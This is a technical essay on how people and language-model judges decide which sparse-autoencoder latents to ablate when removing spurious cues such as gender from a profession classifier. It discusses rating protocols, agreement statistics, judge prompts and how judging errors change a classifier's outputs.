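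The rater marked 337 directions as spurious. A second person checked these and agreed on 322 (95.5%), but never saw the other 9,663 directions, so nobody knows how many spurious ones the first rater missed. Kappa would be 0.98 if the second person had marked none of those as spurious, 0.74 if they had marked 200, and 0.35 if they had marked 1,000. The second person also knew that a colleague had already marked every direction they were checking, which makes it easier to agree.

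However, Neuhaus and colleagues had better evidence than agreement. They searched for real photographs that contained only the supposedly spurious object. Pictures of bird feeders without birds led four classifiers to predict "hummingbird". This confirms that the classifiers used the feeder, which is obviously not a hummingbird. The equivalent for biographies would be texts that contain the cue but not the profession, such as those of female professors in the balanced set.

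The results for images probably make relevance judgments look easier than they are for text. People can usually see whether something is part of an object and point to it. Singla and Feizi warn that their method might not work for signals without a location in the image, such as gender and race. People are also most likely to disagree about what counts as relevant for these attributes.

### A rating protocol

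For a shortlist of 67, two people can rate every latent. At two minutes per latent, this takes each person a little over two hours. At least one of them should have no stake in the result and no part in building the classifier. They should start from a written criterion and practise on about ten latents from outside the shortlist, discussing each one so that they can clear up any misunderstanding of the criterion before the ratings count. They then work alone, answering the same questions about each latent in this order.

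1. What does it respond to? (One sentence, or "no pattern".)
2. Does that describe the person's work?
3. Does it mark gender or any other cue that the criterion excludes?
4. What is the decision: keep, ablate, mixed or unclear?

The separate answers help show why raters disagree. If their descriptions differ, the raters have interpreted the evidence differently and may need more of it. If the descriptions match but the decisions don't, the criterion is ambiguous.

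The "unclear" option keeps guesses out of the data. If both raters must choose a label for ten latents with no readable pattern, and each marks 82% irrelevant as usual, they will agree on about seven by chance. The researchers will then ablate nearly all of those seven with unjustified confidence that they are irrelevant. For kappa, "unclear" should be a separate category, not the midpoint of a scale, because a rater who can't interpret a latent has not judged it half relevant.

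Raters should not see each other's answers, or each latent's estimated effect, the class it favours or any existing description. A rater who knows that a latent pushes the classifier towards "nurse" can easily find nursing in its passages. The list should also include controls in random positions. Showing seven latents twice measures how consistent each rater is, and adding seven random directions measures how often raters find patterns that mean nothing.

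The raters should compute their agreement before they discuss anything, because agreement after discussion partly reflects who is more persuasive. They should then go through the disagreements one at a time and, where possible, settle each with a test. For example, Kissane and colleagues believed that one latent fired when a word that had earlier come before "board" appeared again, but it might instead have fired whenever the model predicted "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk", where the model predicts "board", and the latent did not fire. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, it fired. A minimal-pair edit can similarly test a biography latent.

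If raters disagree because they interpret the criterion differently, they should reword the criterion and re-rate every latent the new wording affects. A third person who hasn't seen the earlier ratings should decide any remaining disagreements. The raters should keep the original ratings so that others can see which decisions were close.

When a list is too long for two people to rate in full, the second rater should rate a random sample that includes latents the first rater kept. In SHIFT, someone who reviewed only the 55 ablated latents could find those removed by mistake but would miss any kept by mistake. Reviewing the 12 that were kept would take less than half an hour.

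## Using a language model as the judge

Two people can rate a shortlist of 67 latents in an afternoon, but not a whole dictionary. Wu and colleagues used a dictionary with 65,536 latents, which would take one person more than a year of full-time work at two minutes per latent. Researchers therefore show the passages to a language model and ask it whether each latent is relevant to the task. This is fast and cheap enough to repeat, but it is only useful if the model's decisions resemble those of a careful person.

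### The judge in the automated version of SHIFT

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that is now several generations old. For each latent, the prompt showed the five passages that activated it most among 10,000 random samples of web text, with the activation printed after each highlighted token. The prompt also included five tokens the latent promotes and four worked examples. Claude had to summarise the passages in one sentence and the promoted tokens in another, briefly discuss its decision, and then score the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4.

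| Score | Relation to the concept |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the evidence clearly concerns it |
| 3 | About half of the evidence directly concerns it |
| 2 | A few passages directly concern it, and others are loosely connected |
| 1 | No passage directly concerns it, but single tokens have a loose connection |
| 0 | No passage has even a loose connection |

Asking for the summaries before the score is a sensible precaution. If Claude makes a strange decision, a reader can use the summaries to check whether it misread the passages or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading.

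The evidence was limited, though, because a latent that fires in one web text out of 5,000 would activate on only about two of the 10,000 samples, too few to fill the list of five. The rubric also counts passages and ignores how much each trigger contributes to the latent's total activation. The invented latent that fires strongly on clinical phrases and weakly on "she" would therefore get a 4 for nurse and a 0 for gender.

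Karvonen and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave a 0 to latents that were related to a concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. The outcome therefore depends on the vaguest distinction in the rubric, between a loose connection and none. For example, one latent in their example prompt fires on "cable" and nearby words in text about electrical installations, and promotes "connector". The concepts listed there are product categories, including cars, musical instruments and software. Cars and electric guitars both need cables, so two sensible people could disagree about whether this latent deserves a 0 or a 1.

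### A kappa of 0.44 from 60 cases

Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 cases by hand, looked at those where Claude's ratings differed from theirs, and revised the prompt. Afterwards, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between Claude and the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They regarded anything above 0.4 as reasonable.

Sixty cases don't determine kappa very precisely. The uncertainty depends on how many of the latents were related to gender, which Karvonen and colleagues do not report. Suppose that the human and Claude each marked 9 of the 60 (15%). Chance agreement would then be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and a kappa of 0.44 would correspond to an observed agreement of 0.857. The standard error would be

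√( 0.857 × 0.143 / (60 × 0.255²) ) = 0.18

and the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.8. If half of the latents were related to gender, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. Either way, the data can't show that agreement was above the 0.4 threshold, or that Claude was better at recognising profession than gender.

In the 15% case, Claude and the human would each mark nine latents as related to gender. Claude would miss about four of the human's nine, even though the two would agree on 86% of all latents.

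The figures may also be too high, because Karvonen and colleagues don't report testing the revised prompt on new labelled cases. If someone tries ten equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest kappa, that kappa will on average be 1.54 standard errors above its true value, assuming the errors are independent. With a standard error of 0.18, this would add about 0.27. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the prompts are all tested on the same 60 cases and their errors therefore tend to be correlated. But a prompt revised to fix particular disagreements will usually do better on those cases than on new ones.

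The true agreement might be higher for two other reasons. Karvonen and colleagues don't say whether they computed kappa on the five scores, which would probably give a lower value, or on the decision between related and unrelated. The human labels must also contain some mistakes, and no judge can agree perfectly with inconsistent labels. Without a second human rater, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from Claude's errors.

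### The same mistake can cause either error

Claude tends to miss relations, and the resulting error depends on how researchers use the scores. If they ablate the latents scored as unrelated to the profession, they can remove ones that the task needs, but if they ablate the latents scored as related to gender, they can leave gender cues in place.

| Judge's mistake | Rule: ablate if unrelated to the profession | Rule: ablate if related to gender |
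|---|---|---|
| Misses a real relation | False removal | False retention |
| Reports a relation that isn't there | False retention | False removal |

Counting a score of 1 as a relation reduces the mistakes in the first row, which protects task latents, but adds to those in the second, which risks keeping more of the cue. For example, one of the five top passages for a "she" latent might be about a hospital. Claude could reasonably give the latent a 1 for nurse, since a single token is loosely connected to the field. The automated SHIFT ablates latents unrelated to the profession, so it would leave this pronoun latent in the model.

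To choose a cut-off, researchers need to know how often the judge misses relations and how often it reports relations that don't exist, measured separately for the task and the cue. Overall accuracy or a single kappa is not enough, because each combines the two kinds of error.

### Scores with and without the judge

Karvonen and colleagues designed the automated judge to help them score SAEs. A good SAE should let someone remove the cue and leave the intended signal intact, so they measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the ablation achieved:

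S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of the original classifier on the intended attribute, A_ablated is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that attribute. A score of 0 means that ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it did as well as training directly on the intended attribute. In the original SHIFT experiment with human judges, these accuracies were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, so the score was (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

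The score depends only on average accuracy, so label-informed selection gets the same 0.86 despite doing worse on the worst group.

Across SAEs, the scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81. This is useful for someone who wants to rank SAEs quickly, since the version without a language model takes seconds. It is much weaker evidence of the judge's reliability, because each data point is an SAE rather than a latent, and a good SAE will tend to score well whichever reasonable list of latents the researchers ablate. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the judge approved every latent on every list, or if its mistakes halved every score, since rescaling the scores doesn't change the correlation.

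Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude judged most of the latents chosen by label-informed selection to be interpretable. A filter that removes few latents changes the scores little, so the correlation could arise with a good judge, a lenient one, or a poor one whose errors affected all the SAEs about equally.

An SAE with random weights provides better evidence that the judge helps. On a related benchmark, which tests whether ablation can damage one classifier without harming others, this untrained SAE did fairly well without the judge. About 9,000 of its latents were active at a time, so ablating some of them could affect a classifier even though they had no clear meaning. A judge that looks for meaning can reject such latents. This makes the judge useful for catching a badly broken dictionary, but that is much easier than separating nursing from gender in a good one.

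The score is also noisy, which would make it difficult to use for comparing two judges. Chanin ran the benchmark version of the test, without a judge, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single-run scores had to differ by 0.031 for the difference to be reliable when 10 latents were ablated, and by 0.086 when 500 were ablated. A judge who kept two or three useful latents from being ablated might improve the classifier by less than these amounts. In simulations where the correct latents were known, the score even fell as SAEs got better if many latents were ablated.

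### Judging a whole dictionary

Wu and colleagues gave a language model a larger role. They didn't restrict it to a shortlist, and they used its decisions while training the classifier. Their SAE decomposed activations from Mistral-7B, an open language model. They trained the SAE further on texts from each task so that its latents would suit that task.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. For each latent, it received the ten text spans, each up to 32 tokens long, from the task data that activated the latent most. It wrote a summary or answered "Cannot Tell", and checked in a separate conversation whether the summary matched the spans. It then rated the latent's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", using guidelines that Wu and colleagues had adapted from earlier work on safety, helpfulness and medical diagnosis.

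The classifier then trained on activations from which Wu and colleagues had removed the flagged latents. They also added a penalty to the training loss:

β Σᵢ |P · vᵢ|

Here P holds the classifier's weights, the sum covers the directions vᵢ of the flagged latents, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages the classifier from using the flagged directions or similar ones, which helps if the judge has missed a latent that resembles a flagged one. But a wrong flag also does more damage than in SHIFT, because it penalises similar latents that the judge chose to keep.

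Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on three tasks: detecting toxic requests to a chatbot, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and distinguishing pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in patient-doctor conversations. For the first two tasks, the test data came from a different source than the training data, so a classifier that relied on quirks of the training source should have scored lower. The table gives accuracy for the preference task and the F1 score for the other two. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

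| Method | Toxicity | Preference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 40.8 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| Early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best method without a judge | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Flagged latents removed, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Flagged latents removed, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

The gain on toxicity is large and consistent across six training runs. The gain on diagnosis could easily be due to chance, because the scores varied by about six points between runs.

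Removing the flagged latents without applying the penalty barely helped, but in SHIFT, ablation alone greatly improved the classifier. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues trained their classifier after the removal, so it could learn to use any remaining traces of the unintended attributes, whereas SHIFT's classifier was already trained when the latents were removed.

These results are only indirect evidence that GPT-4o-mini chose the right latents. Penalising thousands of directions shrinks the classifier's weights in general, which can improve performance on new data whatever the directions mean. This shrinkage probably isn't the whole explanation, because an ordinary penalty on large weights reached only 42.7 on toxicity. A more direct control would have applied the same penalty to the same number of randomly chosen latents.

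Wu and colleagues checked the judge's decisions only through examples, most of which look right. GPT-4o-mini marked a latent for requests to find someone's home address as relevant to safety, and one that fired on the word "According" as irrelevant. But one latent in the preference task fired on a Japanese mayonnaise, two video games, Tina Turner's autobiography and the Goldberg Variations. GPT-4o-mini summarised these as references to diverse cultural items and judged the latent relevant to helpfulness. It overlooked a simpler common feature, a mistake human raters also make. The spans contain names of particular things, often after words such as "called".

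Repeated spans reduced the evidence in some cases. For the home-address latent, five of the ten spans were the same request to find where a boss lives. A judge shown ten spans may therefore have only five or six different examples.

### An audit that covered only accepted latents

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused this judge to find latents that were relevant to a task but inactive in its training data, so that they could write new training examples that activated them. Because the project depended on GPT-4o-mini's labels, they checked some of those labels against human judgments.

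Two graduate-level annotators checked a sample of the latents that GPT-4o-mini had marked relevant for each of three tasks. They saw the same spans in the same format and independently labelled each latent relevant, irrelevant or unclear. A latent was confirmed only if both labelled it relevant, and any disagreement counted as unclear.

| Task | Both said relevant | Both said irrelevant | Unclear or disputed |
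|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Reward modelling | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Instruction following | 86% | 4% | 10% |

Li and colleagues report sampling 100 latents per task in their text but 200 in their table. The 95% interval for an 84% confirmation rate is roughly 76 to 90% with 100 latents and 78 to 88% with 200, so the discrepancy doesn't matter much.

This is a good result for GPT-4o-mini, and it suggests that few of the latents it accepts are clearly irrelevant. That matters most for data synthesis, where a wrongly accepted latent produces useless training examples. For ablation, the important error is wrongly rejecting a relevant latent, because the rejected latents are the ones ablated. Li and colleagues audited none of the rejected latents.

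An audit of accepted latents doesn't measure how many relevant latents the judge rejected, and that number could be large. Suppose a judge accepts 200 of 1,000 latents and rejects the other 800, and 170 of the accepted latents are relevant. An audit of the accepted latents would find that 85% are relevant, much as Li and colleagues did, regardless of how many relevant latents were rejected. If 2% of the rejected latents were relevant, ablation would wrongly remove 16. If 10% were, it would remove 80, almost a third of all the relevant latents in the dictionary.

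The annotators also saw only the strongest spans, as GPT-4o-mini did, so the audit could not reveal mistakes that come from ignoring weak activations.

Another problem is that the two projects used different cut-offs for the same four ratings. The main text and appendix of Wu and colleagues' paper also give different rules.

| Rating | Wu and colleagues, main text | Wu and colleagues, appendix | Li and colleagues |
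|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Probably | Unintended | Relevant | Relevant |
| Maybe | Unintended | Unintended | Relevant |
| No | Unintended | Unintended | Irrelevant |

A latent rated "Maybe" would be a target for removal in one project and for new training data in the other. Li and colleagues audited latents accepted under the most generous rule, so their 84 to 86% figure doesn't apply directly to the stricter rules. A stricter rule would probably accept fewer irrelevant latents and reject more relevant ones.

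### Newer models and easier tests

Language models have improved since 2024, and newer judges agree closely with people on some tasks. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on 30 latents. The people and the model each read 15 passages that activated a latent, described the pattern, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time.

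This task is much easier than judging relevance. In the example prompt, the latent responds to words for round shapes, so the judge must distinguish passages containing words such as "circular" from unrelated passages, including one about a football team. The SAE also supplies a correct answer for every prediction, whereas whether midwifery is relevant to a classifier that must ignore gender has no correct answer unless someone has written a criterion.

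Even on this task, people and the model agreed less well about which latents were easy to predict. Each latent's score is the share of predictions that were correct. The correlations between human and model scores were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators, an average of only 0.74. Most latents score near the top, so one different answer out of 15 can noticeably change a latent's rank.

High scores on tests like this can also come from how researchers build them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test in which a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In stored tests for 500 latents from GPT-2 Small, 91.3% of the activating passages had the strongest token exactly in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that returned "yes" whenever the middle token was marked,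 regardless of the description. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%. The language models probably didn't use the shortcut, because they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it suggested the wrong answer. But if a rule can pass the test without using the description, passing can't show that a judge understood the description. This shortcut doesn't affect the result for GPT-5-mini, because Jin and colleagues left the passages unmarked.

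Chen recommends reporting a judge's score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On passages without the shortcut, one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right description, and at 0.013 when it was given another latent's. The drop shows that the model was using the descriptions.

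The same control works for relevance judgments. Researchers can show the judge one latent's passages labeled with another latent's number and check that its decision is based on the passages. They should also compare the judge with a trivial rule, such as marking every latent irrelevant.

### Random errors, biases and shared mistakes

The same judge can make different decisions when given the same latent twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined this for two OpenAI models that compared and scored answers on 29 tasks, with 50 repetitions of each type of judgment. It distinguished random variation within a judge from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and disagreement between models. This matters because repeating a prompt only helps with the random variation.

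Averages can be stable even when individual judgments are not. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini judged 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This is precise enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but someone ablating latents needs each decision to be right. Wrongly removing one latent doesn't make up for wrongly keeping another. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes a similar distinction and estimates how reliable a panel of judges is on each item, without needing the correct answers.

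Rewording a prompt can also change individual verdicts without changing the totals. Two prompts might each reject 55 of 67 latents but disagree about ten, with five verdicts changing in each direction. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that measuring accuracy alone can miss such compensating changes, so it compares the verdicts that different wordings produce. This comparison needs two versions of a prompt but no human labels.

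Even the order of the evidence can change a language model's judgment. Jiang and colleagues asked a model to find correlations that they had planted in a collection of texts. Reshuffling the texts changed which correlations it found, although the model was set to temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer each time. That setting makes a judge's answers to a fixed prompt more repeatable, but it hides how much they would change if the passages were in a different order.

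Numerical scales can also introduce bias. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that every model it tested changed its scores in response to superficial changes in the scoring instructions, and that each model tended to give particular scores. Stronger models were less affected. Replacing ordinary numbers with Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the reference scores, even though the two scales mean the same thing. In the judge built by Karvonen and colleagues, a slight bias towards 0 over 1 would be enough to change which latents are removed.

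A consistent judge can still be wrong. If a model always treats "nurse" as a sign of gender, it will reject the nursing latent in all ten runs. To detect this error, researchers need human ratings and a measure of how well the raters agree. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small language models with nine annotators whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The annotators agreed so closely that noise in their ratings was unlikely to explain any large disagreement with a model. People are unlikely to agree so closely about whether a feature is relevant to a task.

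Mistakes are harder to notice when one model both explains a latent and judges it. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the summaries, check them and rate their relevance. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 15% of the summaries were wrong. If an independent checker caught 80% of the errors, 3% of the latents would still have a wrong summary. If the checker tended to misread the same passages and caught only 20%, 12% would. Checking in a separate conversation keeps the model's earlier answer from influencing the check, but the model can still misread the same passages.

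Two models from different developers should share fewer errors, although they may still share some because they learned from similar text. Jin and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini scoring with GPT-5 and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between the two sets of scores. Both models come from the same company, so their agreement is a weak test of shared errors.

It is better to check a description against the latent itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that were more active in text containing reasoning than in other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45 to 90% of these latents. They also used a language model to write counterexamples. A judge that had seen only the original passages could easily have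 called such a latent "reasoning", even if asked many times.

### A judge set-up

A language model is most useful as an extra rater when the list is short. For a list of 1,000, the model has to make most of the decisions while people check a sample. The set-up below is for the longer list and again uses the biography classifier as the example.

The prompt should begin with the full written criterion, because even a newer model can't infer the policy on gender without it. The evidence should be the same mix of passages, activation shares and promoted tokens that human raters get, without duplicate passages. The questions could read as follows.

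> 1. In one sentence, what do the highlighted tokens have in common? Consider the words and grammar before the topic. If you find no pattern, answer "no pattern" and stop.
> 2. Does this pattern describe the person's work? Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and name the passages that support your answer.
> 3. Does the pattern mark gender or another excluded cue? Answer in the same way.
> 4. Write two short sentences that should activate the latent if your description is right, and two similar ones that should not.

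Verbal answers avoid the problem of what separates a 0 from a 1, and the separate questions show which relation the judge missed or invented. A short program, rather than the judge, applies the rule for keeping or ablating a feature to these answers, so anyone can see the rule and change it without running the judge again.

| Describes work? | Marks an excluded cue? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keep |
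| No | Yes | Ablate |
| No | No | Ablate |
| Yes | Yes | Treat as mixed and send to a person |
| "Cannot tell" to either, or "no pattern" | | Keep for now and send to a person |

Letting the judge abstain is important because *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that forced choices can exaggerate the evidence for a difference. It also keeps the program from ablating a latent just because the judge could not interpret it.

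The program can run the sentences from the fourth question through the original model and compare the latent's activations. If the first pair doesn't activate it more than the second, the description is probably wrong and a person should review the latent. A judge model from another developer can answer the same questions from the passages, without seeing the first judge's description.

Each latent should get 12 judgments, from two models, two wordings of the prompt and three runs of each combination, with the passages in a new order each run. That makes 12,000 judgments for the whole list. The program acts only when at least 10 of the 12 lead to the same action. If runs were independent, a latent that gets the same action 95% of the time would pass this test in 98% of cases. A latent for which 60% of runs lead to ablation would be ablated in only 8% of cases, whereas a single run would ablate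 it in 60% and give no sign that the decision was close. The runs share prompts and models, so 12 matching answers are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be.

People then rate a held-out sample of latents that nobody used to develop the prompt, which must include some that the judges rejected. If the judges kept 200 latents and rejected 800, two raters could assess the same 100 from each group, in random order and without seeing the judges' answers. At two minutes per latent, this would take each rater just under seven hours. They then settle their differences as they would for a shortlist, which gives one human decision per latent.

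Suppose the human decisions overturn 15 of the 100 keeps and 6 of the 100 rejections. Scaling up each group separately gives these estimates for the whole list.

| | Humans: relevant | Humans: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: keep | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Judges: ablate | 48 | 752 | 800 |

Kappa is 0.76, far higher than in the 2024 study, yet the judges wrongly rejected an estimated 48 of 218 relevant latents, or 22%. The error rate was much lower among rejections than among keeps, but there were four times as many rejections. The 95% interval for the estimate of 48 is about 18 to 100. Even if the raters had found no mistakes among the 100 rejections they checked, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, or 24 of 800 latents.

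If the result is too poor, the researchers can study the errors and revise the prompt. Those 200 latents then become part of the development set, so the new prompt needs a fresh sample. The same applies when a developer replaces the model. Wu and colleagues recorded the exact version of GPT-4o-mini they used, so readers know which judge their results describe.

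## What wrong judgments cost, and how to check a list before relying on it

An audit can estimate how many latents a judge got wrong, but the harm depends on which ones. A single mistake about a pronoun latent can undo much of the benefit of ablation, while dozens of mistakes about rarely active latents may not change any prediction.

### How an error reaches the output

As in the shortlist score, each latent adds its activation times vᵢ · P, the dot product of its direction and the classifier's weights, to the classifier's total. Ablating a set of latents S therefore changes the total for a text by

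change = −Σ fᵢ (vᵢ · P), summed over the latents in S

Here fᵢ is the latent's average activation over the text's tokens. Like the shortlist score, the formula is exact only if the classifier reads the layer that the SAE decomposes. A false removal adds a term that doesn't belong in this sum, and a false retention leaves out a needed one.

Four invented latents show what this does to each group of people.

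| Latent fires on | vᵢ · P | Average activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RN", "nurse" | 1.0 | 2 on nurses | +2 |
| "lecture", "faculty" | −1.0 | 2 on professors | −2 |
| "she", "her" | 1.5 | 3 on women | +4.5 |
| "he", "his" | −1.5 | 3 on men | −4.5 |

The classifier predicts "nurse" if the total is above 0 and "professor" otherwise. The correct list contains the two pronoun latents. The next table gives the total for each group under different lists.

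| Latents ablated | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female professors | Male professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | −2.5 (wrong) | 2.5 (wrong) | −6.5 |
| Both pronoun latents (correct list) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Both pronoun latents and "nurse" (one false removal) | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | −2 | −2 |
| Only "he" (one false retention) | 6.5 | 2 | 2.5 (wrong) | −2 |

If the groups are the same size, the false removal reduces accuracy more, to 50% compared with 75% for the false retention. But the false removal affects men and women equally, whereas the false retention makes the classifier wrong about every female professor.

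### What retraining repairs

Retraining reverses which error is worse. Suppose it only moves the threshold, placing it halfway between the totals for female nurses and male professors, the two groups in the ambiguous training set. After the false removal, the threshold moves from 0 to −1, and the classifier classifies all four groups correctly. After the false retention, it moves to 2.25, halfway between 6.5 and −2. Male nurses, at 2, are now below it and female professors, at 2.5, are still above it, so the classifier misclassifies both groups and again sorts everyone by gender.

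Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, saw a similar contrast in a real classifier. They repeated SHIFT on Pythia-70M, using gender labels instead of a judge to choose the latents. In one test they kept only an eighth of the dictionary, to simulate a dictionary missing important latents. The missing latents had the same effect as a judge's false retentions would, because ablation could not remove part of the cue. After ablation, the classifier matched profession 80.5% of the time and gender 68.2%. Retraining left these figures almost unchanged, at 80.0% and 68.8%.

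They then trained the reduced dictionary further on text similar to the biographies. This time ablation brought the match with gender down to 52.2%, close to chance. Retraining then raised profession accuracy from 89.6% to 93.2% without bringing the match with gender back up.

A classifier can also keep using a cue if near-copies of an ablated latent remain. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, so the combined dictionary held many similar latents. Ablating the 20 latents most involved in predicting gender achieved only 2.1% of the possible improvement for professors and nurses, compared with 4.7% for a single SAE of the same total size. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the combined dictionary had more than 20 similar gender latents and that all of them needed to be removed. Both scores are very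 low, possibly because the classifier was trained after the ablation, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. A judge who rejects seven copies of a pronoun latent and keeps the eighth is right seven times out of eight, but a retrained classifier may still relearn the cue from the remaining copy.

Better retraining can reduce this risk. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with image classifiers that first score a set of human-readable concepts and then predict the class from those scores. After an expert removes some concepts, the method treats their activations as approximate labels for the cue. It then gives each training example the weight

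u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the estimated probability that the example's class and activations come from a shuffled copy of the data, in which chance alone links them. Examples that go against the cue get large weights. For instance, if 90% of nurses and 10% of professors are women, and there are equal numbers of each profession, male nurses make up 5% of the data. They would make up 25% if gender and profession were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 25/5 = 5. Each female nurse gets 25/45, or about 0.56. The full method, which also alters some of the images, improved accuracy for the worst group by up to 26% over the original model.

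Weighting alone would not help with the ambiguous set of female nurses and male professors. Every example would get the same weight, 25/50 = 0.5, because the set has no male nurses to weight more heavily. Somebody would have to create some, for example by editing pronouns. Weighting also makes a false removal harder to repair. If a judge wrongly removes the latent for "RN" and "nurse", nurses whose biographies lack nursing words will get higher weights, which will train the classifier to ignore good evidence.

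### Why a count of errors misleads

Raw agreement, kappa and error rates count every latent equally, but some latents affect the classifier more than others. Suppose ten latents carry gender. The pronoun latent moves the classifier's total by 3.0 and nine latents for first names move it by 0.1 each, for a combined 3.9. A judge who wrongly keeps all nine name latents makes nine errors and leaves 0.9 of that 3.9 in the classifier, while a judge who wrongly keeps only the pronoun latent makes one error and leaves 3.0.

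An error rate should therefore come with the share of the total effect that the wrong or disputed latents account for. Weak latents still aren't safe to ignore, since small errors in the same direction add up.

Average accuracy can completely hide a wrong judgment. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of each group correctly after a correct ablation. If the judge had wrongly kept a weak "she" latent, the classifier's predictions for all women would shift slightly towards "nurse". Accuracy might then rise to 95% for female nurses and fall to 75% for female professors, and the average would still be 85%.

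Two wrong judgments can also go unnoticed in testing because one compensates for the other. If the judge in the four-latent example removes "nurse" and keeps "she", female nurses score 4.5 and male professors score −2. These scores classify both groups correctly, so a test on data like the training set would show no mistakes, even though the classifier is wrong about every male nurse and female professor.

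Average accuracy can change little even when one group's accuracy changes a lot. Muhamed and colleagues measured profession accuracy after ablation. With the full dictionary, further training on biography-like text raised the average by only 1.7 points, from 88.5% to 90.2%, but raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. However, their figures for the ordinary dictionary are identical to those Marks and colleagues had published for human judges. If they are the same results, part of the gain may come from using gender labels to choose latents.

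### Flipping labels on purpose

Li and colleagues tested how much wrong relevance labels matter when the labels decide which latents new training examples should target. For a toxicity detector, they simulated a worse judge by randomly flipping some of GPT-4o-mini's labels or corrupting some of its descriptions, then reran their procedure. The score is AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Overlap is the number of targets that the new and original sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

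| Change | Overlap with the original targets | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.60 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 82.1% | 61.55 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 66.5% | 59.69 |
| 20% of descriptions cut short | 100% | 61.75 |
| 20% of descriptions replaced with another latent's | 100% | 58.85 |

The detector scored 38.97 without any new examples, so even the worst of these judges was far better than none. Flipping labels lowered the score by 1.05 and 2.91 points, both less than the original score's standard deviation of 4.41. The experiment therefore rules out a very large drop in the score at these error rates, but it can't measure precisely how much the flipped labels lower the score.

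Ablation is probably less tolerant of wrong labels. In this experiment, a wrong label meant a few useless or missing examples, and examples written for other latents could partly make up for the gap. In a related test that trained only the detector's final classifier, targeting 30% of the missing latents gave a score of 45.60, while targeting all of them gave 49.12. A procedure that loses 3.5 points when it ignores 70% of its targets will also tolerate some wrong ones. In ablation, a pronoun latent that a judge wrongly keeps affects every biography that contains the pronoun.

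The flips also seem to have been balanced, since the overlap figures exactly match exchanging 21 of the 214 original targets, and then 43, for the same number of wrong ones. By contrast, flipping 20% of the labels on a list of 800 irrelevant and 200 relevant latents would lead to 160 false retentions and 40 false removals.

Most importantly, judges' real errors are not random. In the example with ten gender latents, a judge who wrongly kept two at random would leave 20% of the cue on average. But if the passages shown to judges were unrepresentative, every judge could wrongly keep the pronoun latent. A judge who kept it and one name latent would also have a 20% error rate, but would leave 79% of the cue (3.1 of 3.9). A more informative experiment would flip the labels that judges tend to get wrong, such as those of latents whose weak activations differ from their strong ones.

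### People compared with automatic selection

Comparing whole lists shows how much human selection helps. In the user study in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), 30 people removed unhelpful concepts from image classifiers that had to work in a new setting. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per scenario. Their choices improved accuracy more than random removal did. The gain was over 80% of that from a greedy procedure, which removed whichever of the top ten concepts most improved accuracy, and nearly half of that from fine-tuning. The greedy procedure and fine-tuning both used data from the new setting, which the people did not have.

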